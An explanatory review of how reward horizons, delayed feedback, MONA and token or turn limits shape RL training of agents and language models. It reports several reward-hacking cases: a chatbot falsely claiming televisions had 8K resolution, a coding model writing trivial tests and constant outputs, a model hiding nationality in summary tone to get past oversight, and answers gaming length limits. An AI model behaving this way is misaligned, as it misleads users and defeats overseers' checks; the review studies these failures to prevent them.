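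This isn't specification gaming in the usual sense, because the agent's behaviour scores zero under the objective it has at every step. Each of these objectives ranks collecting the reward above never collecting it, but the objective changes slightly between steps and the plan changes with it, so the agent never collects the reward. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes such changes of plan to bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

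Lattimore and Hutter call a way of weighting future rewards time-consistent if the agent never changes its plans merely because time has passed. They prove that a weighting is time-consistent exactly when the relative weights of future dates stay the same as the agent ages. If the relative weight of two dates changed, someone could offer one reward at each date, sized so that the agent preferred the later reward at first and the earlier one afterwards.

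Ordinary discounting passes this test. Each step multiplies the weight of every future reward by the same factor, 1/γ, so the weights stay in proportion. It is the only kind of weighting that passes among those that depend only on how far away a reward is. A fixed lifetime also passes, because its end date doesn't move. A horizon that is always two steps away fails, because a reward two steps ahead has no weight now and full weight on the next step.

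Hyperbolic discounting, which economists use to describe human choices, can reverse an agent's preference between two rewards as they get closer. It divides a reward by 1 + κd, where d is the delay and κ sets how steeply the value falls. With κ = 1 per day, 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 3.44 and 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the agent prefers to wait the extra day. Thirty days later, 100 dollars today is worth 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent prefers not to wait. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reproduced this kind of reversal in a simulated agent. The agent always planned to take a small immediate reward once more and then leave for a better one, so it never left. It did this at only one of the settings tested, so inconsistent discounting doesn't always cause this problem.

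Repeated postponement caused by a moving horizon also seems to be rare in games. Lattimore and Hutter note that fixed-depth search has a moving horizon but seldom leads to serious inconsistency, presumably because few games offer a reward that keeps growing while the player waits. Berliner's trapped bishop is the closest case in chess, although the program there keeps postponing a loss rather than a gain.

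An agent could also take its future changes of mind into account. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game against its later selves. In Hutter's example, an agent with a two-step horizon would wait if it expected to collect on the next step, and collect now if it expected to wait again. This reasoning leads it to collect by step 3 at the latest. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009), which studies investment decisions, argues that anyone who considers tomorrow's decision must also consider tomorrow's horizon, which extends one day further. Repeating this argument extends the horizon indefinitely.

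### Consistent plans can still be short-sighted

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent in Hutter's example collects at step 10 or 11. Collecting at step 10 gives 0.9 points, and waiting one more step gives 0.99 × 10/11, which is also 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9999, it waits until about step 100. The best time to collect moves later without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, so no single policy is best for all values close to 1. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because the reward depends on the step number, which gives the task infinitely many states.

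Removing discounting altogether makes the problem worse. An agent with a known lifetime of m steps should collect at step m. As m grows, this step comes later and later, and an agent that takes m to infinity never collects, a result Hutter describes as "immortal agents are lazy".

Hutter suggests weights that shrink more slowly than ordinary discounting. If a reward at step i has weight 1 / (i(i + 1)), half of the remaining weight at any age k lies within the next k steps. The agent's effective horizon is then about equal to its age, and its plans stay consistent because each weight depends only on the step at which the reward arrives. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* argues for such weights because a horizon that grows with age avoids the arbitrary time scale of 1 / (1 − γ) that a fixed discount factor always introduces.

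But a young agent then has a very short horizon. In the same example, collecting at step 2 has a weighted value of 1/2 × 1/6 = 0.083, and collecting at step 3 has one of 2/3 × 1/12 = 0.056. The agent therefore collects at step 2 and receives a reward of 0.5, although it could have received 0.9 by waiting until step 10.

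## Feedback given before the consequences are known

A long horizon doesn't help an agent if someone sets its reward before the consequences appear. A judge who scores the racing car on its first lap prefers hard driving, so an agent that learns from those scores will drive hard whatever its discount factor.

Language models are often trained with RLHF, in which evaluators usually compare two answers as soon as they have read them. If the answers contain advice, their value depends on what happens when somebody follows it, which the evaluators have to predict. The answers can influence that prediction, so a model can earn reward by making the evaluators too optimistic about its advice.

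### Advice that pleases at first

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that help simulated customers choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. Each customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three options. The chatbot sees every option's features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer gets a utility of 0 for choosing nothing and −1 for choosing an option that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable option, the utility is the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scores 1.

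During training, the large language model Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and judged which of two conversations served them better. Smaller models learned to act as the chatbot from 10,000 of these comparisons per task.

In the shopping task, Llama-2-7B learned from judgements made at the end of the conversation. Average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility was −0.71. An unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no other outcome scores below zero, so at least 71 per cent of the customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Average utility would have been higher if nobody had bought anything. In one conversation, the trained model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

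Liang and colleagues address this by showing evaluators an outcome before they judge the conversation. After the customer decides, a language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television has 8K resolution. With limited information about the outcome, the same chatbot reached a utility of 0.18 and an average satisfaction of 0.41.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate. Utility still reached 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own training. A poor simulator makes mistakes, but as long as it doesn't see the conversation, the chatbot can't cause those mistakes by misleading the customer. By contrast, an evaluator who sees only the conversation makes the mistakes that the chatbot encourages.

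Hindsight also has a finite horizon. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences and every reward lies between 0 and 1, their estimate of the difference between two outcomes can be wrong by at most γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ), which is essentially the bound for time limits. With γ = 0.99, this is 99 points with no hindsight, 36 with 100 steps and 0.65 with 500. Simulated outcomes therefore delay the cutoff but don't remove it. An evaluator who sees only that a course covered the right topics will still overrate it if it never helps the student find work.

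Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, 100 per version. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
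|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The later ratings and the utilities show which chatbot served people better, but the ratings before the outcome don't, because they differ by only 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.14. In this study, early feedback hid the difference between the two chatbots but did not clearly reverse their order. That is still enough to cause trouble in training, because the early ratings don't penalize a model for misleading people.

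### Judging a clip by its contents or its prospects

People who evaluate robots and game-playing agents often compare short clips instead of whole episodes. The usual learning method assumes that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards inside it. It calculates the probability that someone prefers the first clip by applying the sigmoid function to the first clip's sum minus the second's.

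Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question this assumption with an example. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −1 for a scrape, −60 for a crash and 0 for everything else. The rewards within the clips add up to 0 and −1, so this method predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer the clip in which the car is about to crash.

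Knox and colleagues propose using regret instead, which measures how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When chance plays no part, a clip's regret is

V(start) − (R + V(end)),

where V is the best return available from a state and R is the sum of the rewards inside the clip. The first car starts safely and ends in a position worth −60, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 60) = 60. The second starts in a position worth −1, loses 1 point and ends safely, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. If people prefer clips with less regret, nearly everyone will choose the second.

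In this example, the cutoff lies in the algorithm's assumption that the evaluators consider only the rewards inside the clips. The evaluators can see the crash coming, so they may prefer the second clip. The algorithm would then conclude that scraping a wall is better than driving towards one at speed.

Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people in a simulated delivery task, and found that regret predicted them better than the sum of rewards and led to policies that suited people better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that a related measure, the change in expected return over a clip, also fitted human preferences better than the sum of rewards. But using regret assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task.

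Comparing clips by their summed reward causes another problem when episodes vary in length. Adding a constant to every reward changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing them can't reveal the constant. Knox and colleagues give the example of a task that costs 1 point per step until the agent reaches a goal. A learned reward that is 2 points higher on every step fits the comparisons equally well, but each step then earns a point, and the agent earns more by avoiding the goal. Even unlimited comparisons can therefore produce the incentive to stall described earlier.

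For language models, a whole answer usually counts as a single step. The sum inside the clip is then the reward for that answer, and the discount factor has no effect. Under this assumption, the comparisons contain no information about how much later steps should count, so the designers have to decide that themselves.

When chance is involved, error-free comparisons of outcomes also don't determine the size of the rewards, as with the penalty for a patient's death. Knox and colleagues prove that this can make it impossible to identify the best policy, using a safe action that earns 0 points and a gamble with an even chance of winning w points or losing 10. The outcomes rank the same way whether w is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if w is above 10.

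Hindsight feedback should have the same weakness if evaluators compare one pair of outcomes at a time and say only which they prefer. Liang and colleagues avoid this weakness in their theory by assuming that evaluators choose the worse outcome more often when the two are close in value, so the frequency of these choices indicates the size of the difference.

Regret also suggests another way to use human foresight. The advantage of an action is the negative of its regret, so the best action scores 0 and every other action scores less. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a training method treats these scores as ordinary rewards. If the scores are correct, an agent can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest score at every step and ignoring all later rewards, because the scores already take the future into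 account.

### A short horizon as a safeguard

In the earlier examples, a short horizon did harm because the full return was right and the shortened one was wrong. If the full return is faulty, a longer horizon gives the agent more ways to exploit it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore shortens the horizon on purpose. Its method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an exploit needs at least two steps.

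Training works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action and receives its immediate reward.
2. An overseer estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task and gives this estimate as an approval reward, without observing what actually follows.
3. The learning algorithm reinforces the action according to the sum of these two rewards.
4. Rewards for later actions reinforce only those later actions.

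In effect, MONA sets the discount factor to 0 and replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval. The agent can still learn the early steps of a long plan, but only if the overseer expects them to be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want the agent to push in one box. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

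Suppose the intended route takes 6 steps and the exploit takes 20. The intended route earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 points and the exploit earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so ordinary training favours the exploit. The designers' ideal reward subtracts a point for the second box instead of adding one, so the exploit would score −0.20.

For the approval reward, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the value of each position under the policy that is best for this ideal reward. In the example, a step along the intended route leaves five more steps, so it scores −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. A step towards blocking the camera might leave seven, so it would score −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. The agent takes the intended route because these scores don't include the second point the exploit would earn.

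Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never exploited it and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent of cases. Heath did not repeat the full training runs, so these figures aren't an independent replication. In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always used the exploit, and MONA trained it to stop, so the method can remove the exploit as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

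### Writing tests for one's own code

Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which another model scored for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote a program, which earned up to 1 point for the share of those tests it passed and lost 0.002 points per character. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

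After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. This saved eight characters, or 0.016 points, compared with calling Python's sorting function, as the MONA agent did. Later in training, the ordinary agent's programs simply returned a constant. Both methods used the same rewards, and across ten training runs for each, ordinary training led to a higher measured return, while MONA did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

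Suppose a model writes tests and then a program. Trivial and varied tests are equally correct and both earn 0.1 points, but the program then earns 0.9 points with trivial tests and 0.6 with varied ones. Ordinary training reinforces writing trivial tests with a total reward of 1.0 and varied tests with 0.7. MONA reinforces both with 0.1, so the model has no incentive to make the tests easier for its later program.

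MONA also gives the model no incentive to write varied tests. The good result probably depends partly on how the model behaved before training, since equal rewards for varied and easy tests would not change that behaviour. MONA may even favour easy tests slightly, because the model is more likely to get them right.

### Whose horizon should be short

Liang and colleagues want evaluators to see more of the consequences, whereas Farquhar and colleagues want to keep consequences out of the reward for each step. Their results don't conflict, because the experiments deal with different errors. In the shopping task, a chatbot misleads a customer in a single answer, and the outcome reveals the harm. In the test-writing task, the first step corrupts the later measurement, so rewarding that step for the outcome encourages the exploit. Hindsight is useful if the agent can't influence how the outcome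 is measured. The shopping task met this condition because a fixed table listed each product's features, so the chatbot couldn't change whether a television had 8K resolution.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss this disagreement and consider it safer to keep foresight-based feedback for future superhuman systems and deal with misleading answers in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for judging the answers.

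The argument for a short horizon is that a longer one adds incentives for multi-step exploits. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only those of the current step. In the grid world, longer horizons made the exploit more likely. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, it could have a longer horizon without learning to block it. But designers could choose a safe horizon longer than one step only if they knew how many steps an exploit takes.

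The relationship isn't perfectly regular. In one small task that Farquhar and colleagues constructed, an agent with a one-step horizon earns 91 points and one with a two-step horizon loses 91. An agent with a short horizon can also take the first step of an exploit if that step happens to be rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues also mention a concern that Richard Ngo raised in 2020, that a model may pursue long-term plans its training never directly rewarded. MONA removes one source of such plans but can't rule them out.

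With a short horizon, the reward also doesn't reflect delayed harm unless the overseer anticipates it. MONA would not help the customer who buys an unsuitable television, because the chatbot would still have an incentive to make its answer look useful to the overseer.

The most uncertain part of the argument is whether approval can supply the missing foresight. In theory, a MONA agent is optimal for the original task if approval equals the true value of the next state under the best policy, and it does at least as well as a human expert if approval equals the value of letting that expert take over after the action. But the near-perfect approval in the grid experiment came from solving the task with the ideal reward, and designers who had that reward could train the agent on it directly. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent often needed a longer horizon to complete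 the task, although some horizons still produced good behaviour without the exploit.

A designer who tries to improve approval by checking what really happens can bring the exploit back. In another experiment, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. In the training data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

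The ordinary agent scored higher than the MONA agent, which scored about 0.4, by hiding information about nationality in the tone of its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues then based approval on the decision that a separate, unchanging model made from each summary. The MONA agent learned to influence that model through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that approval depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer rather than on its result.

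Heath tried learned approval in the grid world. One classifier predicted intended behaviour, another predicted the exploit, and the approval reward was the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit but behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to exploit it. The experiment doesn't show whether learned approval is safe, or whether longer training would restore performance.

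MONA may also lower performance by excluding good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who relied on expert judgement would probably have disapproved of it. There is little reason to accept this loss in Go, because the result of the game is a reliable reward. MONA is more attractive when high scores might come from exploits that nobody can detect. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and suggested closer monitoring first, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

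Even with good approval, a short horizon doesn't stop an exploit that takes only one step. In the test-writing task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The length penalty discourages this if the tests are varied, because ten special cases of 40 characters each would reduce the reward by 0.8 points. Without such a penalty, MONA would not prevent this exploit.

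The size of a step matters as much as the number of steps in the horizon. If the model wrote both the tests and the program in a single step, it could carry out the whole exploit within that step, and a shorter horizon would not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

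## Token limits and time-outs in language model training

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training programs limit the number of tokens in each answer. The limit matters most for models that reason at length before answering. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, started from models that averaged more than 10,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Answers that long take a lot of memory and computing time. Agents that use tools, for example to repair software, usually also have limits on turns (an action and the computer's reply) and on clock time.

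An answer cut off at the token limit has no conclusion to grade. A learner with a value estimate could bootstrap from the last token, but the usual method for training reasoning models doesn't have one. Designers therefore score the unfinished answer as a failure, mask it (leave it out of the training update), or reduce rewards according to length.

### Scoring answers as a group

The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt is a rollout. A checking program gives a rollout 1 point if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The learner then compares each rollout with the others in its group:

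standardised score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its score is positive and less likely if its score is negative. A rollout with a score of zero has no effect.

Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains three correct answers, two wrong ones and three that hit the token limit. If correct answers earn 1 point and wrong or unfinished ones earn 0, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. After normalization, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.29 and each of the other five rollouts has −0.77, so unfinished rollouts receive the same penalty as wrong answers.

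This can seem unfair, because an unfinished answer might have turned out right. The designers could instead remove the three unfinished rollouts from the group and mask them. The remaining five have a mean reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.490, so correct answers score +0.82 and wrong answers −1.22. Unfinished answers score 0, which is now better than the score for a wrong answer.

Trainers can also mask the unfinished rollouts but still count them as zeros in the group's mean and standard deviation. The table compares all three treatments.

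| Unfinished rollouts | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Finishing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score zero | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 0% |
| Masked and removed from the group | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 | 60% |
| Masked but counted in the average | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 | 37.5% |

The last column comes from comparing the expected score of a finished answer with the score of an unfinished one. If unfinished rollouts are excluded from the group average, the threshold equals the accuracy of the finished answers. It rises as the model stops finishing doubtful answers, because the remaining answers are more accurate, and an answer with a 65 per cent chance of being right may no longer be worth finishing. If unfinished rollouts stay in the average, the threshold is the share of the whole group that is correct. That share tends to fall as more rollouts go unfinished, which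 weakens the incentive to leave answers unfinished.

Each update makes wrong answers less likely but does not directly change the probability of unfinished ones, so some of the lost probability can move to answers that never finish. This can happen without the model reasoning about the incentive.

### When unfinished answers leave the group

He and colleagues tested all three treatments on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, with 16 rollouts per problem and a limit of about 8,000 tokens (8K). They begin from a formula for the expected reward on a problem:

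expected reward = chance of finishing × accuracy when finished.

A model can raise its reward by finishing more answers or by getting more of the finished ones right. When unfinished answers scored zero, the model began by finishing more. About 40 per cent of answers hit the limit at the start of training. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because far fewer answers hit the limit, while the accuracy of the finished answers fell sharply. Suppose a model finishes 60 per cent of its answers and gets 70 per cent of those right, earning 0.42 points on average. If it shortens its answers, finishes 90 per cent and gets 55 per cent of those right, it earns 0.495. After step 100, the accuracy of the finished answers began to rise as well.

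Masking was meant to focus training on the second factor, the accuracy of finished answers. That accuracy did rise when the unfinished rollouts were removed from the group, but the share of unfinished answers also rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. He and colleagues say this appears to be "a form of reward hacking". In an extreme case, a model that finishes one answer in ten and gets 95 per cent of those right would do better on the second factor than a model that finishes everything and gets 80 per cent right, although it would solve only 9.5 per cent of the problems. Masking the unfinished rollouts but counting them in the average gave results between those of the other two methods, as the thresholds in the table would suggest.

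Of the training studies discussed here, this one comes closest to showing that a model exploited a token limit. The accuracy that training targeted went up, while the accuracy the designers wanted went down. Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on what the limit was for. If answers really had to fit into 8K tokens, the masked model got worse at its task. But He and colleagues used the 8K limit as a convenience and raised it in later stages. When they tested the models with 32K tokens, which is enough for most answers to finish, all three treatments gave the same accuracy on AIME 2024, so by that measure the masked model was no worse at mathematics than the others.

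He and colleagues also suggest that masking left fewer rollouts to learn from, which may explain why accuracy at 32K did not improve. Having fewer rollouts doesn't obviously explain why more and more answers ran over the limit.

They chose to score unfinished answers as zero. In the 8K stage, this cut the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy with 32K tokens available stayed similar. Accuracy and length then rose as they raised the limit. In a separate comparison, a run that moved from 8K to 16K at step 540 ended with about the same accuracy as one that used 16K throughout, and saved roughly 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

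### Masking at longer limits

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, trained another 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and compared masking unfinished answers with penalising them at four successive token limits. Masking clearly helped at 8K, helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without masking did better. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after the 32K stage, with two limits during testing.

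| Benchmark | Masked, 32K test | Not masked, 32K test | Masked, 64K test | Not masked, 64K test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

Doubling the token limit in testing at least halves the gap on both mathematics benchmarks. Part of the advantage there may have come from answers that fitted into 32K tokens. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, the gap stays at about 3 points, so the token limit can't be the whole explanation. The mathematics gaps are also small compared with the noise. Liu and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.7 points for an AIME 2024 average, so a difference of 1.2 points between two models could be due to chance.

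They explain the benefit at 8K by noting that roughly 30 per cent of answers exceeded the limit at the start, and that penalising those answers adds noise to training. This explanation concerns a poor learning signal rather than exploitation. It is also hard to reconcile with the Skywork result, where about 40 per cent of answers hit the limit and masking brought no benefit. The projects used different starting models and training problems, and either difference may matter more than the share of unfinished answers.

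Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, studied the masking of unfinished answers to coding problems, mostly with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. When they masked more of these answers, answer length grew faster and settled closer to the limit. Length grew about as fast when they masked 30 per cent of the eligible answers as when they masked every unfinished one. Performance rose quickly, then declined before levelling off. With more masking, the first peak came sooner but was lower.

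Growth in answer length towards the limit doesn't prove gaming, since Li and colleagues also found that harder problems led to longer answers. The later decline looks more like gaming, but Li and colleagues, unlike He and colleagues, don't separate the chance of finishing an answer from the accuracy of finished answers. The answers also became less varied as masking increased. The model may have been avoiding bad scores by running past the limit, or it may have settled too early on a narrow range of solutions.

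Their remedy is to mask an unfinished answer only some of the time, and only if its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before. Without the second condition, a model could avoid a bad score by filling the remaining space with repeated text. On LiveCodeBench v6, with training and testing both limited to 4K tokens, their full method solved 37.7 per cent of problems and ordinary GRPO solved 35.6 per cent. The full method also changes how randomly the model picks its words and how far each update can go, so these scores don't show how much the selective masking contributed.

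The studies also differ on whether a short limit does lasting damage. Li and colleagues found that starting with a small limit held models back even after they raised it. In the AceReason-Nemotron experiments, 1,200 steps at 8K lowered the AIME 2025 score from 48.4 to 44.6 per cent, but the next stage, at 16K, raised it to 56.7. A run that skipped the 8K stage reached only 51.8. One possible reason for the difference is that a short limit may do more harm to a model that would otherwise have learned to write longer answers. Li and colleagues note that the newer Qwen 3 models tend to write longer answers as training goes on, while Qwen 2.5 models don't, and both mathematics projects trained 7-billion-parameter models derived from Qwen 2.5.

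### Cutoffs that leave nothing to learn

The strongest defence of plain cutoffs comes from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), who wanted short answers for their own sake. In *DLER*, they gave no reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. Earlier attempts to shorten answers this way had lost accuracy, and researchers had responded with more elaborate penalties. Liu and colleagues argue that the learning algorithm's poor handling of the cutoff was to blame, rather than the cutoff itself.

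In one experiment, researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with 16 rollouts per problem. At the start, nearly half the problems earned zero on all 16 rollouts, mostly because every answer was too long. When all the rewards in a group are zero, each equals the group average, so every standardised score is also zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If each attempt at a hard problem has a 2 per cent chance of finishing in time with the right answer, all 16 fail about 72 per cent of the time. At a 20 per cent chance, all 16 fail less than 3 per cent of the time. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model can already solve with short answers.

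Groups with only one or two successes cause a different problem, because each success gets a disproportionately large score. If one rollout in 16 succeeds, the standard deviation is only 0.24, so the successful rollout scores +3.87, compared with +1 for each success in a group with eight. A single lucky answer therefore has almost four times the influence of an ordinary correct one. Liu and colleagues still subtract each group's average but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which reduces the ratio to less than two.

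They made two other changes. One lets an update raise the probability of rare words further than before, because the usual restriction mostly affected words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The other drops groups whose rollouts all failed or all succeeded and replaces them with new problems. Without that step, answers settled at around 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000.

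With all these changes, the average answer across five mathematics benchmarks fell 69 per cent, from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose slightly on all five. When Liu and colleagues replaced the cutoff with other length penalties from earlier work, the penalties shifted the balance between accuracy and length without improving the trade-off. The plain cutoff also takes less computing time, because the model can stop generating at the limit.

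These experiments don't show a model exploiting the cutoff. The limit was part of the task, so a model that wrote less was doing what the designers wanted, and the earlier losses of accuracy came from sparse and distorted learning signals. The method doesn't always preserve accuracy, however. With a different model of 8 billion parameters and a limit of 6,000 tokens, it more than halved the length of answers but lowered the AIME 2024 score from 66.4 to 63.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the public training data, which they consider too easy for such a strong model. Combining the trained model's weights with the original's restored the score and kept most of the reduction in length.

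### Coding agents that never submit

A coding agent that runs out of turns may already have fixed the fault, unlike a model that is cut off before it answers a mathematics problem. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, trained an agent to repair real software, with limits of 150 turns, 108,000 tokens and 90 minutes per rollout. Early in training, about 20 per cent of rollouts hit one of these limits, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests instead of submitting its work. When Song and colleagues checked the code from these rollouts, they found that 24.3 per cent had solved the problem, so about one in 20 of all rollouts succeeded but received no reward.

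The developers of DeepSWE, an earlier coding agent, had recommended giving such rollouts zero reward and masking them to make training more stable. When Song and colleagues tried this, the average reward kept falling until training collapsed. They attribute the different result to DeepSWE's simpler tasks and its lack of the long preparatory training on worked examples that their own agent had. They don't report that the agent had learned to run out of budget to avoid grading. That could have caused the collapse, but it could also have happened, more simply, because the learner kept losing useful information about good attempts.

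Their solution was to submit the code automatically when the budget ran out and give half a point if it worked. Working code that the agent submitted itself got a full point, and broken code got nothing in either case.

Suppose an agent's code has a 50 per cent chance of being right at turn 100, and another 49 turns of testing would raise this to 60 per cent. Submitting at once is worth 0.5 points and submitting at turn 149 is worth 0.6, but running out of turns is worth only 0.3. The best policy is to keep testing and submit just before the turns run out. The agent can do this because the software displays the number of turns remaining after each one.

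The trained agent behaved much like this in tests. Its runs most often lasted 120 to 140 of the 150 turns, while before reinforcement learning it tended to submit sooner. The timing resembles that of the simulated hopper that dived just before its time ran out, but the agent seems to have used the extra turns well. It ran more tests and edited more code, and the share of problems it solved on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 57.8 to 61.4 per cent. This would be gaming only if the designers had wanted to save turns, and their reward did not penalize extra turns as long as the agent submitted in time.

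Song and colleagues still masked rollouts that failed because the machine running the software crashed. Masking is much safer there because the crashes were unrelated to the agent's behaviour. If an agent could cause a crash, for instance by filling the disk, masking would again let it avoid a bad score.

A training system can also impose a time-out that nobody chose as part of the task. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that kept generating rollouts while the learner was updating the model, and discarded any rollout that was more than four updates out of date. The learner needed complete groups, so one slow rollout could make a whole group too old to use. At first the system discarded 27 rollouts per update, partly because one of its six engines was handling 186 requests while others had 8. Spreading the work evenly reduced the number discarded to 0.8 per update. Long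 rollouts take more time, so the time-out probably removed them more often than short ones.

### When quitting is the cheapest way to fail

Designers can subtract a small amount from the reward for every turn or token instead of imposing a sharp cutoff. But if a task is so hard that the agent expects only penalties, it does best to end the episode at once.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for repairing a fault and loses 0.002 points every turn. If it makes an honest attempt and fails after 100 turns, it scores −0.2, whereas if it gives up after two turns, it scores −0.004. A 100-turn attempt that succeeds with probability c has an expected score of c − 0.2, so the agent should quit at once unless its chance of success is above about 20 per cent. It therefore abandons the hard tasks, from which it has the most to learn.

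Making the penalty smaller helps less than this calculation suggests, because group-based training divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When every rollout fails, length is the only difference between them, so the division cancels the size of the penalty. For example, a group of eight failed rollouts might have one that quit after two turns and seven that ended after 100. Without a length penalty, all eight score zero and nothing changes. With one, the rollout that quit scores +2.65 and the others −0.38, whether the penalty per turn is 0.002 points or a millionth of a point. The update therefore teaches the agent to give up sooner. Dropping groups in which every rollout fails, as in the DLER experiments, would prevent this as long as the program checks for success and not just for equal scores.

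Liu and colleagues used no length penalty in Arctic-SWE. Their agent had up to 100 turns and 131,072 tokens, and had to submit its work explicitly. A rollout that used up either budget ended at once with zero reward, which counted towards the group's average, so failing after two turns earned the same as failing after 100. Their main run on the original tasks, in which they also didn't divide by the standard deviation, raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 47.4 to 62.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

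This doesn't show that a length penalty would have taught the agent to quit, because no comparison run used one. The zero reward also wasn't enough to keep training stable. In a test on 160 practice tasks, an agent trained with this rule reached a success rate of about 74.5 per cent, but its performance then collapsed as it began to write badly formed commands. Training became reliable only after Liu and colleagues also checked the exact text of each command and corrected several faults in the training system.

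In a later run, the reward for invalid rollouts was −1 instead of 0. If running out of budget counts as invalid, failing early again scores better than failing late. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of running out would average −0.1 by trying and 0 by submitting a useless repair at once. It could avoid the penalty by submitting whatever it had at turn 99, but only if it kept track of its turns.

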